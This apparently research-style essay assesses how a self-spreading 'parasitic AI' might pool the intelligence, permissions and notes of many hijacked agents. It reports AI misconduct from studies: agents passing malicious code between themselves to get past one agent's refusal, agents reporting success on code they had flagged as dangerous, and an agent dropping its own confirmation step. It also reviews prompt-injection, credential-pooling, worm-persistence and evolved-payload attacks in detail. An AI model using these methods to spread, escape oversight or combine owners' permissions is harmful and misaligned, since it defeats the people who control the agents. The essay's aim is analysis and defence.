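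Kim and colleagues also found that agents without contact repeated each other's errors and had no chance to correct them. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. They also report that groups without contact amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused.

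Hosts running on different models would probably make more varied mistakes. A parasitic AI could get some of this variety without trying, because it spreads among agents that different people have set up. But if the payload's wording works well on one model and poorly on the others, most of the agents it captures will run on that model and share its weaknesses. A payload that worked on many models would give the group more variety, though many of the extra hosts might be weaker.

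Extra attempts are useful only if some host can recognize the one that worked. A host can check a password by trying it and a program by running its tests, but it has no comparable way to check a six-month strategy. METR's November update suggests that models are much weaker at this kind of judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A thousand hosts could easily produce a thousand strategies, but choosing among them would still depend on the judgment of one host, or on a vote among hosts with similar blind spots.

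### Thinking at the owner's expense

A parasitic AI could have its hosts do some of its thinking while they went on with their ordinary work. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a tool that did its advertised job but sometimes added an unrelated question to the result. An agent using the tool answered the question as if it were part of its task, then finished what its owner had asked for. Answering didn't exceed the agent's permissions, because it required only thinking.

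The hidden questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 77.25% of them correctly, averaged over several agent frameworks. Across four models in one framework, the rate ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76% for GPT-4o. Each hidden question usually used more than 6,000 tokens, increasing the token use of the owner's task by an average of 18.62%. It added an average of 3.33% to the task's running time, or about three seconds.

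Suppose 1,000 hosts each did ten jobs a day and answered one hidden question per job. The parasitic AI would get 10,000 answers a day, using about as many tokens as 1,900 ordinary jobs. Much of that token use came from the model rereading the host's existing context, and only a small part came from writing the answer. The thinking would also be split into thousands of short, separate pieces. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use it to gather information or write routine text. They didn't test complex tasks, and expected a lower success rate on them.

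The models also did worse on hidden questions than on the same kind of question asked normally. DeepSeek's average when hijacked was about ten points below its published MMLU score of 87.1%. Gemini's score fell by almost half, from 83.4% to 43.6%. A host may therefore perform worse for a parasitic AI than for its owner. Zhang and colleagues propose giving the same question to several hosts and comparing the answers. This could remove mistakes caused by distraction, which would probably vary from host to host. It wouldn't help much with questions the model gets wrong even without distraction.

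In this experiment, people chose the questions and a server they controlled collected the answers. A parasitic AI would need a shared store for the answers and a host to write the questions. Breaking a large problem into questions that strangers' agents can answer separately is often the hardest part of solving it, and is hard to do with the spare capacity of an agent that is busy with something else. The payload might therefore have to take over a whole session, which the owner would be more likely to notice.

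### Which jobs a group does better

A group of hosts is well suited to searching a million public files for exposed passwords. The hosts can divide the files among themselves, searching each file takes little skill, and a host can check a password by trying it. A thousand weak hosts could finish long before the best single host. The same applies to testing many programs for a known kind of flaw. For jobs like these, adding hosts does more than multiply their weaknesses, contrary to what those who expect a low ceiling say.

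Running an operation that has to adapt to each setback is different, because every decision depends on the earlier ones and takes judgment that nobody can check at the time. At most, a rogue AI could run such an operation about as well as the best host that will obey it, and it could do worse if it passes the work among several hosts.

Many large jobs include both work that can be divided among hosts and decisions that one host has to make. A thousand hosts might gather information about a company, but one host then has to decide what it means and what to do next. That host can consider only what fits in its context window, and its judgment limits how useful the others' work is. A parasitic AI would therefore want its strongest host in this role, but it has no manager to assign it and may have no reliable way to tell which host is strongest.

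## Do permissions add up across hosts?

A parasitic AI can carry out a plan only if its hosts have the necessary permissions. Few owners give one agent all the permissions that a large operation needs, but an AI with many hosts might combine the permissions that different owners gave their agents. How far it can do so depends on what the hosts can pass to one another.

### Messages and credentials

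Suppose for now that every host obeys the payload completely. An action means a specific operation with specific content, such as emailing a certain file to a certain address. A host can perform an action only if it has both permission for the operation and access to the content.

Hosts that act alone can use their permissions only with the information they can find themselves. A thousand mail assistants could send email from a thousand accounts, but each could write only about what it had read.

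Hosts that pass requests and results to one another can each use their permissions on information from the whole group. This makes more actions possible without changing any host's permissions. If one host can read a secret and another can email outsiders, together they can leak the secret, which neither could do alone.

Hosts that share credentials can use each other's accounts directly. They can then do more than they could by asking the account's usual agent to act, because a credential often allows more than the agent's own tool does. For example, a tool that only reads a calendar may hold a token (a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password) that can also be used to edit the calendar. A copied credential also keeps working after the owner has cleaned or switched off the original host. Hosts may also come across credentials that nobody meant an agent to use.

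Messages and shared credentials can expand what a host can do, and they never reduce it. A host acting alone can perform the operations its owner permits on the information it can get itself. With messages, it can perform those operations on any information the group can get. With shared credentials, it can also perform the operations those credentials allow, and whatever it reads in the newly opened accounts adds to the group's information.

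### An example with three hosts

Imagine three hosts connected with a small company. The mail assistant can read and send the office manager's email. The coding agent belongs to a freelance developer and can edit the company's website and run commands on the developer's computer. The finance agent can read invoices and bank balances and prepare payments, but the bank releases a payment only after the company's director confirms it on her phone.

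| What the hosts share | What they can do |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Send email as the office manager, change the website, read the accounts, draft payments |
| Requests and results | All of that, and also email the bank balances to an outsider, publish private email on the website, and draft a payment that fits a real email conversation |
| Credentials as well | All of that, and also read the mailbox from the developer's computer after the office manager has wiped the mail assistant, and enter any account whose password turns up in the email or the code |
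| Out of reach in every case | Release a payment without the director, sign a document in person, enter an account for which no host has or finds a credential |

Only the bank's enforcement of the approval stops the coding agent from making the payment. Suppose instead that the finance agent's framework asked the director for approval, and the bank accepted any instruction that came with the finance agent's credential. The coding agent could then take the credential and pay without asking anyone. A company with this setup would still say that its payments need human approval, although it would not be protected.

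An approval rule that exists only as an instruction to the agent is even weaker, because the model can ignore it, as Muruaga points out in *Bounded Agents* (2026).

The example also complicates the moving-ceiling view, which holds that owners' permissions limit what a payload can achieve. When hosts exchange messages, the limit becomes the combined permissions of all their owners, and no single owner agreed to that combination. When hosts use credentials they find, they can exceed even that limit by entering accounts that no owner connected to an agent.

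### The confused deputy

Computer scientists have known for decades that a program can use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The standard account, *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), tells a "nearly true story" from the computing company Tymshare. Customers used a shared compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records.

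A customer could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which that customer had no right to access. The compiler was allowed to write in that directory, so the operating system let it write the output there, and the billing records were lost.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the company and the customer, and had no way to keep them apart. He proposed using a *capability*, an object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

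A host is in much the same position as the compiler, because it acts on a payload's instructions with its owner's authority. Capabilities are harder to apply to a host, though. The compiler received the customer's file name through a known channel, so a programmer could attach the customer's authority to that channel. A host can find a request anywhere in the text it reads, and then has to work out whose request it is.

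### When one agent refuses and another acts

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested what happens when confused deputies work together. The researchers used three open-source frameworks that split a job among several agents. One agent reads files, another browses the web, another runs code, and in most set-ups a coordinator decides which agent goes next. The researchers planted a web page that imitated an error message. The browsing agent reported the error, and the rest of the system trusted the report because it came from another agent, then tried to fix the problem by running the attacker's code.

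On average across the models, the attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the set-up. One combination of model and set-up ran the code in every trial. Earlier kinds of prompt injection, which target a single agent, succeeded in at most 1% of trials in the same systems.

Systems running on GPT-4o never executed harmful code of this type when a user directly asked them to, but they did so in 58% to 90% of trials of the web page attack. In some runs, the code was executed even though an agent had recognized the danger. In one, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In others, the coding agent added warnings to the code but reported success to the coordinator, which ordered it to run the code.

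These models date from 2024, and newer ones resist simple injections better, but later experiments still found the same weakness between agents. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware when asked. Seventeen did so when the request was in the user's prompt, and 15 when it was in a document the agent retrieved. All 18 did so when another agent passed the request on, including models that had refused it when it came from a prompt or document.

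In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a system that closely matches the case of hosts sharing messages. One agent could query a company's staff database and another could send email, but neither could do both. A coordinator connected them. Ordinary access control made the private part of the database available only when an employee with the right clearance was using the system. The attacker planted text in the public part. When a cleared employee later asked a harmless question, the database agent could read the planted text, fetch social security numbers and get the coordinator to have the email agent send them out.

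At least one version of the attack worked on four of the five models. GPT-4.1-mini leaked the data about once in four to nine questions, and GPT-4.1 about once in 17 to 56. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked it about once in 500 questions in one condition, and never in the others. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in the main test, but sometimes leaked the data in a variant where the attacker wanted it copied into the public part of the database instead of emailed.

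Naik and colleagues also tested a mix of models. With Claude Sonnet 4 as coordinator and GPT-4.1-mini in the other roles, the system leaked about once in every six to 16 questions. The weaker model had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose from the stronger one. The strongest models tend to be the hardest to take over, but a parasitic AI may not need to take over a strong, well-connected agent if a weaker host can send that agent a request that looks innocent.

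But in all three experiments, the agents belonged to one system whose designers had set them up to cooperate. Hosts with different owners would have no coordinator and might have no reason to trust each other's messages. The experiments are good evidence that permissions combine inside one company's system, but much weaker evidence that they combine across agents with different owners.

### Agents that take orders from one place

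Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander*, a March 2026 post by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, comes closer to the case of separate hosts. Rehberger used prompt injection to hijack OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw agents. Each then regularly checked a server he controlled for its next task, written in ordinary language. He could name a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. In one demonstration he asked an agent to open an email inbox, take a screenshot and upload it.

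The agents did not have to be built to work together or have information about each other. Each used its own permissions and sent its results to the same place, where a human operator could use them to set a task for another agent. Agent Commander was not a parasitic AI, because it relied on this operator as a manager, and a parasitic AI would have to work without one.

Control was also unreliable. Some hijacked agents followed only part of their instructions, and one eventually ignored them altogether. Another noticed the planted instructions while summarizing its notes for the day. Rehberger expects attackers to lose exact control over what happens as they rely more on agents. This is a bigger problem for an operation that needs each of several hosts to complete its task than for gathering information, where a missing result does little harm.

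### Checks on combinations

Owners can try to control combinations of actions as well as single actions. Muruaga argues that checking each action separately is not enough, because an agent allowed to read confidential documents and to send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. His system records what an agent has done in a session and blocks forbidden pairs of actions, such as reading a secret and then writing to an outsider. It also narrows an agent's authority each time the agent delegates part of its task.

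To test the system, Muruaga assumed that the model had already obeyed the attacker. The check stopped all 544 attempts to steal data in one benchmark. When he removed a single pair from the forbidden list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on someone listing the right combinations in advance. In another benchmark, the check reduced the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated human could approve blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

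The record covers only one session. In Muruaga's own tests, the system let through an attack split across two sessions, a limitation he acknowledges. Work that passes between hosts would get through the same way. One host could read the secret today and leave it in a shared store, and another could send it tomorrow, so neither session would contain a forbidden pair. If the hosts had different owners, no one would hold both records.

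Narrowing authority at each handover has a similar gap. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked to summarize something and should not also inherit the right to change files. It describes the principle as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not yet a consensus. According to *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), no widely deployed system completely solves the problem for agents that delegate to each other. Even a complete solution would cover only official delegation. A host that finds a request on a message board receives no authority from whoever wrote it and acts with the full authority it already has.

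### What stolen tokens can open

A theft in August 2025 illustrates how much access the credentials of a single AI product can give. The attackers were people, and the AI did nothing wrong. Salesloft sold a chatbot called Drift, which talked to visitors on corporate websites and passed promising ones to the sales staff. To do this, Drift needed access to other systems belonging to Salesloft's customers, especially their Salesforce databases of clients and sales.

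McDermott Will & Schulte's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June and had stolen the tokens that connected Drift to other applications. From August 8 to at least August 18, the intruders used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. The intruders also stole tokens for hundreds of other online services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, according to Krebs on Security (2025).

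The attackers then searched the copied data for more credentials, including passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and the data service Snowflake, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Larsen, Lin and colleagues judged that collecting credentials was the campaign's main purpose. People paste credentials into support requests and forget about them. Shared credentials can therefore give a group more access than any owner granted, because one token can open a database that contains the key to something else. The agents in the July 2026 incident also pooled credentials.

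Such intrusions can be hard to notice. Krebs on Security cites the security specialist Joshua Wright, who coined the term "authorization sprawl" for one reason they succeed. Attackers who use legitimate tokens stay within already-granted access, so they may not set off any alarms.

The attackers read email from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that their owners had specifically connected to Drift, not other mailboxes at the same companies. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens, which cut off that route for every customer at once.

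A parasitic AI would seldom start with this much access. The thieves got hundreds of companies' tokens from one supplier, but a typical host would hold only one owner's credentials. The comparison fits best if the payload reached an agent at such a supplier.

### Hosts that wait for more authority

Permissions also change over time. An owner may connect an agent to a calendar in March and to a company's cloud account in June. If the payload has been in the agent's workspace files since March, it gains access to the cloud account without infecting anything new. A list of what hosts can do today may therefore understate what they could do later.

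*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines how a dormant compromise could turn into a disaster. Matsuoka calls the scenario "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that activates a hidden condition in an army and turns it against its commanders. In his main example, a company runs the same agent on laptops, on the machines that build its software and in its cloud administration. A shared memory record contains a hidden rule to delete everything within reach, including backups, when certain subjects come up together. Months later, an ordinary-looking email triggers the rule by mentioning those subjects.

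Some of the agents can only draft text, so the rule does nothing there. But they can still pass the rule to agents with more authority, and they become dangerous themselves if they are given more permissions. In *AgentWorm*'s laboratory tests, some hosts likewise spread the payload even though a filter stopped them from executing it.

Matsuoka uses a small model to show why weak hosts matter. It divides agents into a well-connected group and a more isolated group with tools. Each infected agent in the connected group infects on average 0.75 others in its own group and 0.40 in the isolated group before someone removes it. Each infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 others in its own group and 0.55 in the connected one. The infection would die out in either group alone, because each case causes fewer than one new case within the group. But the groups reinfect each other, so the total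 grows by about 9% per generation. The numbers are invented and don't estimate real spread, but the example shows how an owner who looks at one group at a time could misjudge the danger.

The analysis is more reassuring about defense. The disaster happens only if the rule is present, survives, gets its trigger, has authority over something valuable, and outlasts attempts to contain the damage and recover, so removing any one of these conditions prevents it. A company can remove two of them without recognizing malicious text, by enforcing approval outside the model and by keeping backups where no agent can alter them. Matsuoka found no public record of the whole chain occurring up to August 5, 2026. He also warns that evidence for each step separately doesn't show that the steps would work together.

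### What does not add up

Human approvals do not add up across hosts. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, distinguishes actions that need every relevant person's authority from actions that need only one person's. If a payment needs the director's approval, a thousand hosts without it are no closer to making the payment than one host. Muruaga's system goes further and ties each approval to one exact action, so a host can't reuse it for another.

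More hosts give a rogue AI more chances to find a careless approver. If one bad payment request in a hundred gets through, a thousand requests to a thousand different owners would produce about ten payments. But each payment would be within one owner's limits, so together they would not give the AI the power to make one very large payment.

Credentials expire, which limits how many a group of hosts can accumulate. If the group acquires five new credentials a day and each works for ten days on average, it will settle at about 50 working credentials, whether it runs for a month or a year. It can hold more only by finding them faster or choosing ones that last longer. A plan that needs two particular credentials works only if both are valid at the same time.

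Some actions need a body or a legal identity. No number of mail assistants can plug in a server or show a passport at a bank. A host can email a person and ask them to do these things, but the person may refuse or report the request. The identity limit is weaker where a website accepts a saved login as proof of identity, because a host can then act in its owner's name.

Hosts can combine their permissions only if they share a message channel or a store. Without either, each host acts alone, however many there are. But it is hard to isolate hosts completely and still have them do useful work. Rehberger points out that attacks on sandboxed agents often still succeed because the agents pass messages on, for instance when one agent summarizes an email for another that has more authority.

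## Can written notes replace a continuous mind?

A parasitic AI can use a host's intelligence and permissions only while a session lasts. Any task that outlasts the session depends on what the host writes down and how it interprets those notes in later sessions.

### A model with a notebook

In theory, notes are enough. A language model that has a limited context window and always gives the same answer to the same text is equivalent to a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Such a machine can't check whether every bracket in an arbitrarily long formula has a partner, because it would eventually have to count higher than its states allow. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) proved that an external memory removes this limit, so a model that can read from and write to one can in principle carry out any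 computation that a computer can.

Schuurmans treated the model as a processor and gave it a table of named entries as memory. One entry holds the current instruction. A small program fetches this instruction, fills in any stored values it mentions and sends the result to the model. The model's answer contains new values for some entries and the next instruction. The program copies these into the table and repeats the cycle until it reaches an instruction to halt. The program does little more than match patterns in text, so the model does nearly all the computing.

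To prove that this setup could compute anything, Schuurmans made it imitate a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program given enough time and an endless tape to write on. The machine had 15 states and two symbols. At each step it reads a symbol, writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and enters its next state. Its rules cover only 29 cases, so Schuurmans could test them all, and Google's Flan-U-PaLM model got every one right. With randomness switched off, the model would give the same answers every time, so the machine could run for any number of steps without a mistake. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) later concluded that a model doesn't strictly need the external memory, though such additions are useful in practice.

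The proof shows what is possible in principle, not what is practical. Each call to the model moves the machine one place along its tape, so even simple arithmetic could take thousands of calls. The memory has to be unlimited, and nobody else can be editing it. The machine is reliable because every case that could arise was tested, which nobody could do for an agent reading notes about a stranger's email. If each step had a 1% chance of an error that ruined the job, a hundred-step job would succeed about 37% of the time, and a thousand-step job about once in 23,000 attempts. Even with these tiny instructions, Schuurmans found the model's behavior brittle. Some other models failed, and Flan-U-PaLM couldn't reliably handle an instruction of the form "if this, do that, otherwise do the other".

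### How long a payload lasts

A parasitic AI would keep its notes in its hosts' workspace files, which the owners and agents also edit. *AgentWorm* (March 2026, later revised) tested how well a payload survives in such files. An infected agent persuades another agent to copy the payload into AGENTS.md, and the new host then passes it on in shared chats.

The researchers ran unmodified OpenClaw agents in a closed testbed, with five models, three ways of delivering the payload and three versions of the payload. They ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination. A trial counted as a success only if the host saved the payload, carried it out after a restart and passed it on, which happened 63% of the time. The rate was 40% for Kimi K2.5, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron 3 Super, 78% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 84% for MiniMax M2.5. All five are open-weight models, and the strongest closed models might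 resist better. The most successful delivery method was an add-on package called a skill, which worked in 82% of its trials, apparently because the models scrutinized a package's setup instructions less than messages or web pages.

Once the payload was in the file, no host removed it. In 90 further trials it was still there after five restarts, and hosts carried it out after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route. Ignoring the payload in one session only delays it, because the next session loads the same text. But these trials apparently used only MiniMax M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, and five restarts in a row are a mild test. Over months of ordinary work, an agent would probably revise AGENTS.md many times, and its owner might read it.

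Some hosts spread the payload without executing it, and the researchers call them "asymptomatic carriers". Agents on Kimi K2.5 saved the payload in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but executed it in only 48%, because the model often refused the command when it came up after the restart. When the researchers restricted the commands that agents could run, no agent executed the payload, but 75% still saved it and 70% passed it on. Writing to a file doesn't go through the command tool, so the restriction didn't affect it.

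Sandboxing stopped the whole cycle in tests on four of the models. The agents' edits went into a temporary container that disappeared at the end of the session, so the real AGENTS.md never changed. Sandboxing would presumably also prevent an agent from saving its own lessons in that file, which is a real drawback for the owner. None of the 50 backups and live configurations that the researchers found on GitHub had sandboxing switched on, though people who publish their configurations may not be typical.

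Written warnings were less effective. The strictest one, which prohibited changing workspace files at the request of outsiders, reduced the success rate from 65% to 37%. When the warning and the payload were in the same file, the models tended to give them equal authority and follow whichever was more specific.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, suggests that the weakness is common to many frameworks. It examined three open-source frameworks, which it left unnamed while their developers worked on fixes. A program traced how each framework uses its files and found 31 places where an agent could save text that would later re-enter the model's context. Payloads persisted and spread in all three frameworks, and passed between frameworks unchanged. The agents' existing permissions were enough to save and reread the text.

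Files that list scheduled tasks were riskier than identity files such as SOUL.md. The frameworks put scheduled tasks where the owner's request normally goes in the prompt, so the model treats them as work to do now, while identity files go with the background material. A task file also lets a parasitic AI act repeatedly, because the framework wakes the host at regular intervals to read it. The evidence for the difference is weak, since the study reports compliance only as "high" or "lower". The two models it names, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but both are far behind current models.

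The study proposes marking any file that an agent writes after reading outside material, then refusing to load that file while the agent has tools that could do harm. In the one framework where the researchers tried it, this rule and several related ones blocked every attack they had demonstrated. Agents' ordinary notes rarely have such marks. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) describes a plain memory store whose entries don't record their source, so a note that merges an outsider's claim with the owner's looks like any other new note. In a labeled version, the merged note takes the lowest trust level of its parts, and untrusted notes expire after 20 sessions, so a parasitic AI would have to keep reinfecting its hosts.

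### What agents achieve with notes

Ordinary agents show how much an AI can do with notes when nobody is trying to remove the notes. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler from scratch. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux for three kinds of processor. Each session began in a fresh container with no memory of the earlier ones, and no agent managed the others. The agents relied on the code itself, on progress files that Carlini had told them to keep current, and on small text files in which they claimed tasks.

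Forgetting between sessions doesn't rule out a large project, but Carlini's agents worked under favorable conditions. He spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that kept them on track, and the tests had to be nearly perfect or the agents would solve the wrong problem. At first each agent could pick a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one giant task, so all 16 hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. They made progress again only after Carlini used an existing compiler to split the job into parts. Toward the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and Carlini couldn't fully fix this. A parasitic AI would have no one outside it to write the tests or reorganize the work.

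Notes have also supported work that is hard to divide. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had an agent spend a few days writing software that predicts patterns in the afterglow of the Big Bang. A small error early in the calculation distorts everything after it, so the work suited one agent going step by step. The agent kept a progress file, which Mishra-Sharma calls its "portable long-term memory". The file had to include failed approaches so that later sessions wouldn't try them again. The agent could check its work against an established program throughout, and its results came within 1% of that program's. The agent still spent hours on bugs that a cosmologist would have spotted instantly.

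A break between sessions can even help. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills, and that some begin wrapping up early when they think they are near the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early so much that summarizing the old conversation wasn't enough, and the engineers had to clear the window and start a fresh agent from a handoff file. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so they could run it in one continuous session.

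Agents are also becoming more continuous. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide when to act. Laude Institute's *Headlong* (2026) introduces an open-source framework whose agents keep thinking between messages. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has been testing a mode in which its coding agent creates follow-up tasks for itself across sessions. A parasitic AI would benefit if more owners adopted such agents, as the moving-ceiling view predicts.

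### What the notes leave out

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) interrupted coding agents partway through their work and had other agents finish it from the same half-finished files. Successors that also got notes typically needed 20% to 46% fewer steps than those with only the files, and successors that got the full record of the earlier work needed 57% to 59% fewer. The notes mainly saved successors from rediscovering what had already happened. The effect on success was smaller. With Qwen as the successor, 46.4% of jobs succeeded with files alone and about 51% with notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

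Notes lose more when the agent is still trying to understand something. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds of a game and remembered everything, or a new agent played each round after reading a note of at most 300 characters from the previous player. The rules of every game fit within 300 characters, and agents given the rules at the start nearly always did well, so neither the length limit nor the agents' skill was the main obstacle. All six models learned less with notes than with continuous memory. For most of them, a chain of eight agents got only as far as a single agent had after about four rounds.

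Liu then changed one feature of the chain at a time. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average score, out of 5, in the last four rounds of the ten games where it lost the most.

| What the agent had at the start of a round | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |
| Its own continuous memory | 4.24 |

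The gap between the first kind of note and continuous memory is 2.59 points. Writing each summary from the last one accounts for 1.82 points (70%), and compressing the full record once accounts for another 0.82. A fresh agent with the full record did as well as one that had played every round, so at least in these games, a written record could replace a continuous mind, though a string of short summaries could not.

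Liu's explanation is that agents write down their conclusions but leave out puzzling observations, because they don't know that these matter. Later agents then can't compare those observations with puzzling ones of their own. Once a note stated a rule correctly, the next note kept it 89% of the time, but a rule missing from one note appeared in the next only 14% of the time. Asking for a more structured note made little difference, while allowing 1,500 characters raised the score from 1.65 to 3.83. The loss almost disappeared in games that the model could solve within two rounds.

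A parasitic AI should therefore find it easier to preserve a settled instruction than an unfinished investigation. Newport's comparison with a game of telephone fits the investigation better than the instruction. OpenClaw's usual routine has a similar weakness. The workspace template in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes instructions for an agent to review its daily notes and distill them into MEMORY.md, so that file is a summary of notes. The daily files stay on disk, however, and a host could reread them if it had a reason to.

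An agent that relies on notes can also easily lose the reasons for its earlier decisions. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) points out that an agent rereading its files learns what they contain but not why it arranged them that way, or which questions it had deliberately put off. It may then duplicate or contradict its earlier work. The proposed remedy is a log with a few lines per session about the decisions made and the reasons for them.

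An agent also has to judge which notes to trust, and current agents are bad at this. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined how two agent systems stored proposals that users never acknowledged. Between 86% and 100% of the stored proposals appeared as confirmed information. A host could similarly write down a guess about what an account can access, and later sessions would treat it as fact.

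An agent can also keep following a note after the situation that prompted it has passed. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent during a clean-up that there is no need to check first. The agent writes itself a note not to ask for confirmation, and later sends a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Such an agent would be a convenient host, because it would have dropped one of its safeguards before any payload arrived.

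Even correct notes may not last. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes an agent running on GPT-4o-mini that deleted 86 notes in one update, leaving five, and later gave a confident wrong answer. The payload in AgentWorm's trials survived every restart, but a parasitic AI could lose its working notes in a similar update. More careful memory cleanup might threaten the payload too. One example is "dreaming", a process described in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) that helps Claude organize its memory and correct mistakes.

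### A budget for one host

Suppose a host model has a context window of 200,000 tokens and that each token is about four characters. The notes in KC and Budathoki's experiment typically added just under 3,000 characters to a successor's first prompt, and the full record added about 80,000. The payload's length below is an assumption.

| Text | Characters | Tokens | Share of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
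| Payload | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Short notes on one job | 3,000 | 750 | 0.4% |
| Full record of one job | 80,000 | 20,000 | 10% |
| The most OpenClaw loads from workspace files | 60,000 | 15,000 | 7.5% |

The payload and short notes total 7,000 characters, which is less than 1% of the context window but about a third of what OpenClaw will normally load automatically from one file. The full record is too long to load this way. According to *Memorix* (2026), ordinary files enter the context only when the agent opens them, so a host could fail to open the record. AgentWorm's payload succeeded in 57% of trials in the Hermes Agent framework, compared with 91% for skills in OpenClaw. Hermes shows the model only a short description of each skill until the agent opens it, though it also scans skills for dangerous commands.

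The host also has to spend effort on its owner's task. An agent sends its whole prompt to the model at every step, so a 20,000-token record adds 20,000 tokens each time. Carlini's sessions used about a million input tokens each on average and cost about $10. Suppose a host does that much work for its owner every day, and the parasitic AI adds 5%, or 50,000 tokens. The host could then take two extra steps a day with the payload and the full record in its prompt, or 28 with the payload and short notes. Both figures are optimistic because the prompt would also contain the owner's material and the results of earlier steps, though providers' discounts for repeated text would allow somewhat more steps.

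Short notes are much cheaper than the full record, but they lose half-formed ideas. If a parasitic AI used the full record more often, the owner's bill would rise and the owner's own work might slow down.

At 50,000 tokens per host per day, a project the size of Carlini's compiler would take 1,000 hosts about 40 days, even if they divided the work perfectly and reread nothing. A plan that needed only one decision a week would use far fewer tokens, since a single host could read the full record and make the decision well within one day's allowance.

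## Does a plan survive being copied from host to host?

Notes can carry a task from one session to the next within a single host. But a parasitic AI would lose hosts regularly, so a long plan would also have to pass to new ones. A language model often does the copying, and each host copies the version it received, so changes to the plan can accumulate.

### The virus chain

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured this drift in August 2026 with an experiment they call the virus chain. It imitates a large, loose network in which agents meet briefly in pairs and then forget the meeting. The agents in their other experiment worked as a coding team and could keep talking.

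Each agent had its own isolated computer with two files, an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md that went into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before anything else. The first agent's SOUL.md contained only the payload, while every agent it met had OpenClaw's standard text. The two agents in a pair could exchange messages for a set number of turns or ignore each other. The framework then cleared their contexts, so only what was in the files survived. A language model read the new agent's files and counted the agent as infected if the files reflected the payload's content and would probably lead the agent to spread it in its next session.

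The newly infected agents then met fresh ones, and so on. To keep the total from growing too large, the researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop and divided them among the latest hosts. The probability of infection at each hop, *p*, is the share of its meetings that end in infection. A payload tends to spread exponentially if each host meets more than 1/*p* new agents.

The researchers developed the payloads with a simple evolutionary method. In each round, a language model wrote variants, the researchers tested them on two-hop chains, and the best became the starting point for the next round. Some payloads promoted a harmless cause such as whale welfare, and others promoted the supremacy of AI or the global dominance of one country. The researchers evolved the harmless payloads on Claude Haiku 4.5 but used Gemini 3 Flash for the harmful ones, because no harmful ideology spread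 among the Haiku agents.

The researchers then ran chains of up to ten hops and scored infection and ideology separately. An agent counted as infected if its files contained anything it was likely to pass on, even if the original ideology had disappeared. To check for the ideology, the researchers asked the agent a question that might bring it out. In the test for AI welfare, for example, a user planned to shut down some outdated agents and wanted advice on doing it smoothly. One infected agent replied that it was the wrong mind to ask. A judge scored each answer from 0, for no trace of the ideology, to 2, for a clear commitment.

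Some payloads kept their ideology mostly intact along the whole chain. In others, the ideology score fell over successive hops but the infection rate did not, so the payload kept spreading after its content had changed. Many payloads that did well over two hops lost their ideology over longer chains, so a short test can make a payload look much more stable than it is.

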